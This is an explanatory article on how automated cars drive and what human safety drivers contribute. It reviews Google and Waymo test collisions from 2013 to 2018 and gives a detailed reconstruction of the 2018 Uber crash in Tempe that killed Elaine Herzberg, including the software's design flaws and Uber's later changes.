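# Self-Driving Car Crashes and the Case for Human Safety Drivers

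## How automated cars drive and what safety drivers do

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a car, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Google began work on one in 2009, in the project that became the robotaxi company Waymo. Uber, Tesla, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and others have since tested their own on public streets. The companies have usually put a trained employee, called a safety driver, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. How much protection a safety driver provides depends on the kinds of mistakes the software makes and how much time the driver has to notice them.

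### From the sensors to the steering

Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of an automated car, in the same lane. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of what the car's computers do next. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and covers an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The design is old, but the order of the steps its computers followed is still the easiest introduction to how automated cars drive.

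The car first has to detect that something is there. To do this, Uber's car had one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return to measure the distance to an object and, over many pulses, its three-dimensional outline. Uber's had a range of just over 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the long-range scan on Uber's car reached 180 metres. Cameras capture colour and lettering, so only they can tell a red light from a green one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes similar roles for the three sensors, and adds that radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. Tesla is relying on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but Waymo's engineers argue that better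 software cannot make up for what the sensors miss.

At 45 mph, the highest speed at which Uber allowed testing in Tempe, a car covers about 20 metres a second. It would reach a stationary object at the edge of a 100-metre lidar range in five seconds, and a cyclist riding ahead of it in the same direction at 12 mph in just under seven. Everything that happens after detection, including the safety driver's reaction, has to fit into that time.

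Next, the software combines the readings from the different sensors into a list of objects, works out the heading and speed of each, and classifies each by giving it a label. Uber's system had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and a fourth, "other", for anything it could not identify.

The label matters because the next step, path prediction, depends on it. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object from its previous positions and a goal typical of objects with that label. A bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of continuing along the lane with the traffic. So if the software has labelled our cyclist correctly, it predicts that she will carry on ahead. If it has labelled her "other", she has no goal. Uber's software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. A mistake at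 one step can therefore make the next step produce a wrong answer, even when that step works exactly as its engineers intended.

Planning then sets the car's path. Uber's engineers had mapped every test route in advance by driving it manually with the sensors running, and the software used the mapped route as its first plan. It kept revising that plan as objects appeared. If the cyclist's predicted path crossed the car's, the software would slow the car or steer around her. Control, the last step, turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats continually with new measurements.

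### What the software learns from data

Engineers can build any of these steps by writing rules or by training a neural network. Training means feeding the network many examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the ones the engineers want. Nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out every cyclist from the pixels of a camera image, including one in a rain cape, on a cargo bike or with a child on the back, so classification was an early candidate for learning. Planning relied on hand-written rules for much longer. Uber's practice of giving each kind of object a standard goal also seems to have been a hand-written rule.

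Machine learning has since taken over a larger share of the driving software. Waymo used to run many small specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to notice when a light changes. It now calls that arrangement unmaintainable at scale and has merged the models into a few large ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further with end-to-end systems, neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands with no hand-built steps in between.

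Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, argued for end-to-end networks in a post that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises. In training, the correction for a bad steering or braking output runs backwards through the entire network, including the part that processes the camera images, so every part is adjusted to improve the final driving rather than an intermediate score. Elluswamy also points to judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to go round a puddle or cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane. Passing a cyclist on a narrow road is a similar judgement, which a network can learn from human driving without anybody defining how much room is enough.

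Engineers cannot check a trained network the way they check ordinary safety software. With ordinary software, a reviewer takes a requirement, such as a minimum distance when passing a bicycle, finds the lines of code that implement it, and confirms that they do. A trained network has no such lines. Its behaviour is spread over an enormous number of weights, none of which represents a bicycle or a distance. Much of that behaviour was learned from examples and never specified in a written requirement, so a reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The company therefore has to test the network on as many cyclists as it can find or simulate. These tests give weaker evidence about a cyclist unlike any in the sample, which is why so much of the debate over validation, the gathering of evidence that a system is safe enough to use, is about miles driven and statistics.

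A hand-written rule can be easy to read and still be unsafe. "Treat an unidentified object as stationary" is clear, but it is a poor rule to apply to somebody who is crossing the road. The advantage of separate steps is that they leave a record. The NTSB's investigators could tabulate what Uber's software had labelled the pedestrian, and where it had predicted she would go, at moments a few tenths of a second apart. With a network that goes straight from images to steering, there may be no label to look up, although Tesla has built tools meant to make its network interpretable.

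Waymo has tried to combine the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end, like Tesla's, but also produces an explicit list of objects and road features. A separate program checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. This is Waymo's account of its own product, and Axios notes that the standards it wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo also describes the checking program as "AI-based", and if parts of it are learned, they need to be validated too. Still, checking whether a proposed path hits a detected cyclist is a much narrower task than driving, so a program limited to such checks is probably easier to test.

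### Who must watch the road

Most discussions of automated cars refer to six levels, from 0 to 5, defined by the engineering association SAE International. The levels describe how a person and a machine divide the driving roles, and the most useful distinction between them is who has to watch the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) expressly denies that a higher level is better.

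| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must act if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | The system | A person, when the system asks |
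| 4 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a person could | The system | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. In *Levels of Automation*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the human role at both levels as "You drive, you monitor." This applies even when the driver isn't using the steering wheel or pedals.

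At Level 3 the person may stop watching but has to stay ready to respond. SAE compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without having been watching the alarm. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to take over.

At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over while the car is within its operational design domain. This is the set of conditions the system is designed for, such as particular streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day. In Tempe, Uber's covered pre-mapped urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped area, but the safety driver had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

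The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue driving. A Level 4 system has to reach it without human help. The car could pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on or, depending on the failure, stop in its lane. SAE asks for risk to be reduced, but considerable risk may remain, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can still obstruct other vehicles.

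SAE assigns a car's level by what the developer intends the finished product to do. A test car intended to be Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 from its first day of testing, even though a person has to supervise it throughout, and SAE considers it incorrect to label such a car Level 2. The safety driver must still watch the road as closely as any Level 2 driver.

### The safety driver's job

The NTSB describes the procedures that Uber's operators were supposed to follow at the time of the Tempe crash. Once the system was on, the operator had to monitor both the road and the system, and take control in an emergency to avoid a collision. The operator had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake so that they could take over quickly. They also had to report anything unusual through a tablet computer mounted in the car.

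A switch from automated to manual control is called a disengagement. Either the safety driver or the system can start one. In Uber's car, the driver only had to touch the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, or push a red knob on the console. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the system sounded an alert, and if nobody responded, it sounded another and began to slow the car. After a sudden fault, such as a sensor error or a data recording problem, the alert came only at the moment of disengagement.

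All these alerts concern problems that the software can detect in itself. Mislabeling a cyclist doesn't trigger an alert, because no part of the system has broken. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. The safety driver has to notice such errors from the road alone, by seeing that the car should be braking and isn't. She has to do this even after hours in which the car has braked every time, when people's monitoring tends to decline, an effect psychologists call automation complacency.

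The owner of a car with Level 2 driver assistance has much the same task as a safety driver, but she is a customer who has bought a finished product, and she has no employer to train or check on her. A safety driver is an employee in a supervised test of a system that its developers expect to fail now and then, and they have accepted those failures on the understanding that the driver will catch them.

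In driverless operation, the car has no safety driver. The company may still provide remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the software. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software still does all the driving. If the remote person steers and brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. Remote assistance suits a car that has already stopped, but it probably would not help one with a cyclist two seconds ahead.

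Waymo argues that miles driven with a human supervisor cannot replace driverless miles, because people may unconsciously smooth over the unusual situations that would expose a system's weaknesses. The argument serves the interests of Waymo, which has logged 200 million driverless miles, but it is plausible. If Waymo is right, some of the evidence on whether a car can do without its safety driver can be gathered only after the driver is removed, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof of safety beforehand.

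### Who regulates what in the United States

NHTSA regulates the vehicle. It sets federal safety standards for new cars, investigates suspected defects, and can order manufacturers to recall defective cars, including those with defective software. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes of vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. At the time of the Tempe report, however, NHTSA did not require an ADS to pass any test before going on the road. The NTSB complained in 2019 that NHTSA's three successive policy documents on automated vehicles offered no way to evaluate such a system, and that companies could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment.

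The states regulate drivers through licences and traffic law, and they also largely decide who may test an automated car and on what terms. Their rules vary widely. Some require a permit, while Arizona at the time of the Tempe crash had no process for reviewing the safety of a company's plans before testing began.

Congress charged the NTSB with investigating accidents, determining their probable cause and recommending changes, but gave it neither kind of power. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. After the Tempe crash, it made recommendations that NHTSA and Arizona were free to decline. It asked NHTSA to require the self-assessments and evaluate them, including how companies make sure their safety drivers stay alert. It asked Arizona to require every developer to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive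 safety drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

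## Google and Waymo test-car collisions, 2013 to 2018

About five years before the Tempe crash, Google filmed its own employees failing at the job that safety drivers do. Google was then developing a system that would drive on freeways while the owner stayed ready to take over. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), which Google published before the project took the name Waymo, describes the trial. Volunteers who did not work on the project commuted in Google's Lexus cars. They merged onto the freeway, settled into one lane and switched on the automation. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they were on camera.

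The volunteers liked the car. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the cameras filmed a man turning around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Waymo first showed the footage publicly in October 2017. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) describes people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. Google's post dates the start of the trial to autumn 2012, while Arab News dates the filming to 2013. Neither source mentions a collision or an injury.

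Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but distracted drivers take a long time to regain control. The post cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At highway speed, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, said that the company decided a couple of days after the napping incident to work only on full automation.

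These anecdotes come from Google, which later promoted a car with no role for the driver. Google did not say how many volunteers took part or how much of the time they looked away. Still, some volunteers didn't watch the road, even though they had promised to and knew their employer was filming them.

The decision changed the product Google planned to sell, but Google still tested its cars with employees in the driver's seat to monitor the software. It had to hope that training and assigned duties would keep them more alert than the volunteers had been.

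### The bus on El Camino Real

The safety driver was paying attention when Google's best-known collision happened on El Camino Real in Mountain View. The street's right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic, and Google's cars had annoyed other drivers by waiting in the middle of the lane to turn right. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), engineers had begun programming the cars to keep close to the kerb several weeks before the collision, so that others could pass on the left.

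On 14 February 2016, a Lexus in automated mode stopped for sandbags around a storm drain in its path. It let some vehicles pass, then began angling back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph. A city bus was approaching from behind at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield, because the Lexus was ahead of it. The Lexus hit the side of the bus.

The safety driver had seen the bus in his left mirror and, like the software, wrongly expected it to slow or stop. The contact came about three seconds later, according to Google's accident report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by Live Science. The car was moving at 2 mph, so a touch on the brake would have stopped it almost at once. The driver had time to prevent the collision but saw no need to brake.

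The impact tore off the car's radar and flattened a tyre, and the transit agency put the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000 (Pritchard, 2016, *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*). Nobody was hurt. Footage from the bus showed little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front, which makes the guess look optimistic. The transit agency concluded that its driver was not responsible. Google accepted "some responsibility", though Chris Urmson, who headed the project, said the matter was "not black and white" (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). Three months earlier, Google had said that its self-driving car had not caused any of its 17 minor accidents in more than two million miles (Shepardson, 2016, *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus*).

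Google changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. Urmson said his team had also added 3,500 new tests, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, although Fortune (2016) reported that he described 3,500 hours of tests. He expected worse days to come.

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed Google's plan for cars without steering wheels, said the collision showed the need for a licensed driver who could take over. The car already had such a driver, as California law required. The driver might well have caught a different mistake, such as the car failing to detect the bus. But a human backup is a weak check on software whose mistakes look like reasonable driving, and Google was programming its cars to drive more like people.

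The collision also shows that test mileage can quickly go out of date. Google had reported that its cars drove about 400,000 automated miles on city streets between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision. This was before the cars began driving close to the kerb, so the record contained little evidence about how they would move back into traffic.

### Two safety drivers in 2018

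In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo minivan ran into the median of a freeway near the company's Mountain View office. The technology news site The Information first reported the crash, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* and Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* both rely on that report, and neither gives the minivan's speed.

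The safety driver was alone and appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. His foot then touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation. He didn't respond to the bell signalling manual mode or to a second alert, and woke when the car crashed. He was unhurt, no other vehicle was involved, and Waymo reported moderate damage to a tyre and the bumper. He no longer works for the company.

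Letting a driver take over by touching a pedal makes sense if he is awake, because he doesn't have to look for a button. But an accidental touch also turns off the self-driving software. If The Information's sources were right, the software may have been driving well until the sleeping driver turned it off, in which case the minivan would have been safer without him.

Waymo responded by putting two safety drivers in each car on night shifts. It had previously cut the number from two to one, according to Quartz. A second driver can wake the first or notice that he needs a break, but doesn't fix the problem with the pedal. The car could also slow down when nobody responds to its alerts, as Uber's car did when it reached the edge of its mapped area.

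A motorcyclist went to hospital after Waymo's next crash. *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), which Waymo filed with the DMV, describes a minivan driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real on the morning of 19 October. A car on its left began to move into the middle lane to get round a box truck. The safety driver quickly took control and steered towards the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved into that lane from behind the minivan to overtake it, and the motorcycle collided with the minivan's right rear corner. The minivan's bumper had minor damage, and the report does not describe the rider's injuries.

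Krafcik wrote in Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist. The driver had been watching the car on his left, and when he took over, he did not have the information the software had gathered by tracking vehicles on every side. He acted "out of an abundance of caution", according to the DMV report, and a takeover is usually considered the safe choice, but this one removed control from a system that could detect the motorcycle.

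Krafcik also claimed that the software would have avoided the collision. *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), published by The Truth About Cars, responded, "Of course it would have." Google (2016) had described the method behind such claims in a monthly report. After each takeover, the company replays the situation in a simulator to predict what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. In the replay of this collision, the minivan slowed and shifted slightly within its lane.

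The sarcasm is partly fair. The claim is Waymo's own, and Krafcik's post includes no recordings or simulation data for outsiders to check. Waymo should at least have been able to tell from the car's logs whether the software had tracked the motorcycle and predicted its path. It is harder to know whether slowing the minivan would have avoided a collision altogether, because that depends on how the merging driver and the motorcyclist would have responded. The simulation relies on assumptions about those responses, and the bus collision came from a wrong assumption of that kind. But slowing down from 21 mph is not a demanding manoeuvre, and the claim is probably right.

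Krafcik apologised and said Waymo was always working to refine its testing programme. He did not announce any specific change.

### Routine collisions in test fleets

The NTSB reviewed Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018 and counted 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, excluding the fatal Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car: 25 hit it from behind and eight sideswiped it. In two others, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car.

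Uber's cars were the striking vehicle in only two collisions. In one, the car hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane. In the other, an oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This was another takeover that ended in a collision, though hitting a parked car was probably much better than a head-on crash.

Google's cars had nearly a dozen collisions in and around Mountain View between spring 2014 and February 2016, and in most of them another driver rear-ended the Google car. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) cites a study of automated-vehicle crashes from 2014 to 2018 that attributed 94% of them to other parties.

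Collisions in which another vehicle hits a test car are not always minor. On 24 March 2017, a driver in Arizona failed to yield to an Uber test vehicle and hit it, leaving it on its side. Nobody was seriously hurt, but Uber suspended its Arizona tests while it investigated (Morris, 2017, *Uber Suspends Arizona Self-Driving Tests after Crash*).

These counts show which vehicle hit the other but not what the test car did in the seconds before, so they don't establish that the software drove well and other people drove badly. Google (2015) lists a Prius that another vehicle hit from behind in October 2012 while it was stopped at a traffic light, and the Prius seems to have done nothing wrong. But if a car brakes sharply for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, it has helped to cause the collision, even if the driver behind was following too closely and is blamed. Google programmed its cars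 to drive conservatively, and it knew from the traffic backing up behind them on El Camino Real that their habits could irritate people.

Researchers could test whether driving style matters by comparing how often, per mile, other drivers hit automated cars and human-driven cars on the same streets, but the numbers are often missing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report the miles they drive.

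Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Its own recent figures list 57 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, compared with 102 expected from human drivers over the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that automated cars attract rear-end collisions. But the 44% reduction is the smallest for any crash type in Waymo's table, and the table doesn't separate crashes where Waymo's car was hit from those where it hit another vehicle. The figures are also little evidence of how Uber's software performed in 2017.

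Safety drivers make the early collision counts harder to interpret. A safety driver can often stop the car from hitting something, but can do little about a vehicle coming up from behind. So if safety drivers are doing their job, other people will have caused most of the remaining crashes, even if the software is poor. Consumer Watchdog cites Google's report to the DMV on 15 months of testing, during which safety drivers intervened 69 times and the system handed over control another 272 times. Collision counts leave out these events, some of which might have become collisions in a car with nobody at the wheel.

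A count limited to DMV forms marked "Autonomous Mode" can also miss crashes that happen just after a takeover. It leaves out the motorcycle collision, for which Waymo checked "Conventional Mode" because its driver was steering by then. In their study of later crashes in San Francisco, Chen and Shladover excluded manual driving but kept cases where the automation had disengaged right before the crash, because they considered the automated system responsible. Under their rule, the software would be responsible for the motorcycle collision, even though the safety driver made the lane change.

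## The 2018 Tempe death: what Uber's software did

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. An Uber test car in the right-hand through lane hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and the safety driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

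Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which was early enough to avoid hitting her. The software tracked her from then on but did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct the seconds in between.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
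|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
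| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

In the last two seconds, the car was already slowing down for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg.

### How the software lost track of her

The software used radar data to label Herzberg a vehicle and estimate her speed. When the lidar detected her four tenths of a second later, the software treated her as a new object. It did the same each time her label changed, discarding her tracking history, the record of where she had been.

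The software could not detect movement from a single position, so after most label changes it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software combined them with the label's standard goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along the lane. For about two and a half seconds, its predictions therefore switched between an object standing still and one travelling up the left lane alongside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the software did not brake.

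Her movement was easy to predict. The lane widths in the NTSB's report suggest that she walked roughly 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, at a brisk and fairly steady pace. If the software had kept her earlier positions and extended her path in the same direction, it would have predicted that she was about to enter the car's lane, even without classifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

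Uber may have had a sensible reason for discarding an object's movement history when its label changed. A changed label can mean that the software has confused two nearby objects, and giving one object the other's speed could make the car brake unnecessarily. But labels are also likely to change repeatedly when an object is hard to classify, as a person walking beside a bicycle at night is, so the software discarded the history when the label was least reliable.

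The rule of treating "other" objects as stationary made this worse. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and the software had changed her label back to "other". It planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking in. Three tenths of a second later, it labelled her a bicycle again, placed her fully in the car's path and determined that the plan would no longer work. Even then, it predicted that she would travel along the car's lane, as though she were cycling ahead of it. The software detected the collision risk from her position, but never predicted that she would cross the road.

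Uber's software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, so Fortune (2019) slightly overstated the problem when it reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

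The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In its account of the data, it says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it says that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS. If the first explanation is right, her location influenced the label, and the software was less likely to recognise pedestrians where drivers do not expect them. If it was an ordinary classification error, the missing goal for jaywalkers may have made little difference in this crash, since that goal would have applied only to someone labelled a pedestrian. Either way, losing the tracking history looks like the most damaging of the three design choices, because keeping it would have helped under any label.

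### The second without braking

Once the software had identified the danger, another set of rules prevented it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Limiting jerk makes the brakes come on gradually, which is comfortable for passengers but means the car takes longer to reach full braking.

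In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, it held back the braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second, but the car gave her no alert when it began. What happened next depended on whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision:

- If it could, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed.
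- If it could not, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It would not brake as hard as it was allowed to merely to soften the impact.

Under these rules, waiting made hard braking less likely if the danger was real and the person kept to the same course. An emergency was by definition a situation that the car could not escape by braking within its limits. A second later, the car would be closer and would usually need to brake even harder. The software would therefore brake hard only if something had changed, for example if the person had moved away or the original estimate had been wrong.

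Uber wanted to prevent false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid something that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, the most common kind of crash in Uber's test fleet. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action might be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining that delay with software that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

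The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, says Uber told investigators that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The later documents show that the system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only after the delay and only if braking would prevent the crash.

The next three paragraphs cover how much immediate braking would have helped. The author calculated the figures from the speeds the NTSB published, ignoring the short delay before brakes take effect.

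The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, moving at 19.3 metres per second. If it had started braking at once, within both limits, its deceleration would have grown by 5 m/s² each second. After *t* seconds, its speed would have been 19.3 − 2.5*t*² metres per second and it would have travelled 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It would have reached her in about 1.2 seconds and hit her at 15.6 metres per second, or 35 mph. Including the slowing already under way for the turn lowers this to about 31 mph. The car needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so it would have hit her before braking as hard as Uber allowed.

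Without the jerk limit, the car could have braked at 7 m/s² from the start. Its speed at impact would then have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. Stopping in time would have taken about 8.5 m/s², which was above Uber's limit but below the 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could manage on that stretch of road. Even at 9 m/s², a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have been enough to keep the car from stopping in time. When action suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 metres away, too close for any brakes to make much difference.

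A correct prediction slightly earlier, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have given the car room to stop. At that point the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle travelling up the left lane, and the car was about 47 metres from her. Stopping within both of Uber's limits would have taken about 42 metres. The software would not have treated this as an emergency, so it would not have suppressed braking.

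Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin made a similar estimate from the preliminary figures. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes him as saying that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the final 1.3 seconds, which would have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. His estimate matches braking for exactly 1.3 seconds at 6.5 m/s², the emergency threshold in the preliminary report. A braking car would have taken longer than 1.3 seconds to reach her and so would have slowed further, which is probably the main reason his figure is higher than 18 mph. Uber's jerk limit would have prevented the car from slowing to either speed.

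### The Volvo brakes that Uber switched off

The XC90 had Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to disable the system.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real problems, since a car with two automated systems controlling its brakes could behave unpredictably. But Uber's software had stricter limits on emergency braking than the system it replaced.

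After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on the car's video. In the model, City Safety detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations. In some of these, slowing down was enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three variations, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

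Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is generous for a person in dark clothing at night. The pedestrian became visible in the car's forward video only about two seconds before the impact, although the NTSB found that people at the site could see much better than the video suggests. Volvo's results also look slightly better than City Safety's stated capabilities, which covered pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph and speed reductions of up to 28 mph. The simulated car was going a little faster than 43 mph, and it slowed by more than 33 mph in the three variations with a collision. The stated limits may have been cautious, or the model may have been too favourable.

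Physical tests provide some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of the technology had avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at up to 37 mph. Together with the simulation, these tests make it likely that an ordinary XC90 with an equally inattentive driver would at least have hit Herzberg much more slowly, though they don't show that she would certainly have survived.

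City Safety would have been useful even if it performed worse than Volvo's model predicted. It didn't depend on Uber's labels, tracking history or path predictions, so a mistake in those would not necessarily have disabled it. The two systems could still have failed together in conditions difficult for any camera or radar. Independence matters more in a backup than driving ability, and City Safety had to do only a small part of the driving task.

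### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its public-road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then it had solved the two problems that had led it to turn off City Safety, Volvo's warning and automatic braking system. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system would control the brakes in a given situation. City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

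Uber also changed the design choices that had contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the action suppression period in stages, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. The car would now brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second. Assuming the cap on braking stayed at 7 m/s², a car that started braking 22 metres from Herzberg would have hit her at about 24 mph, by the author's calculation.

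Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical documents behind its final report, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash. The car could have stopped by decelerating at less than 3 m/s², so the emergency rules would not have applied.

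This test was necessary but fairly easy to pass. Uber's engineers knew exactly where Herzberg had been and how the old software had failed, so they could have fixed this case without fixing similar ones. A more informative test would have varied her speed, clothing, direction and position beside the bicycle, and included people the engineers had not studied in advance. The September version also contained other changes, so the result does not show which made the difference. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its technical changes before the crash.

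Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. But Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. At lower speeds, a car has more time to check what it detects and needs less distance to stop. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily on Mill Avenue.

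### Fifty thousand trips along the same route

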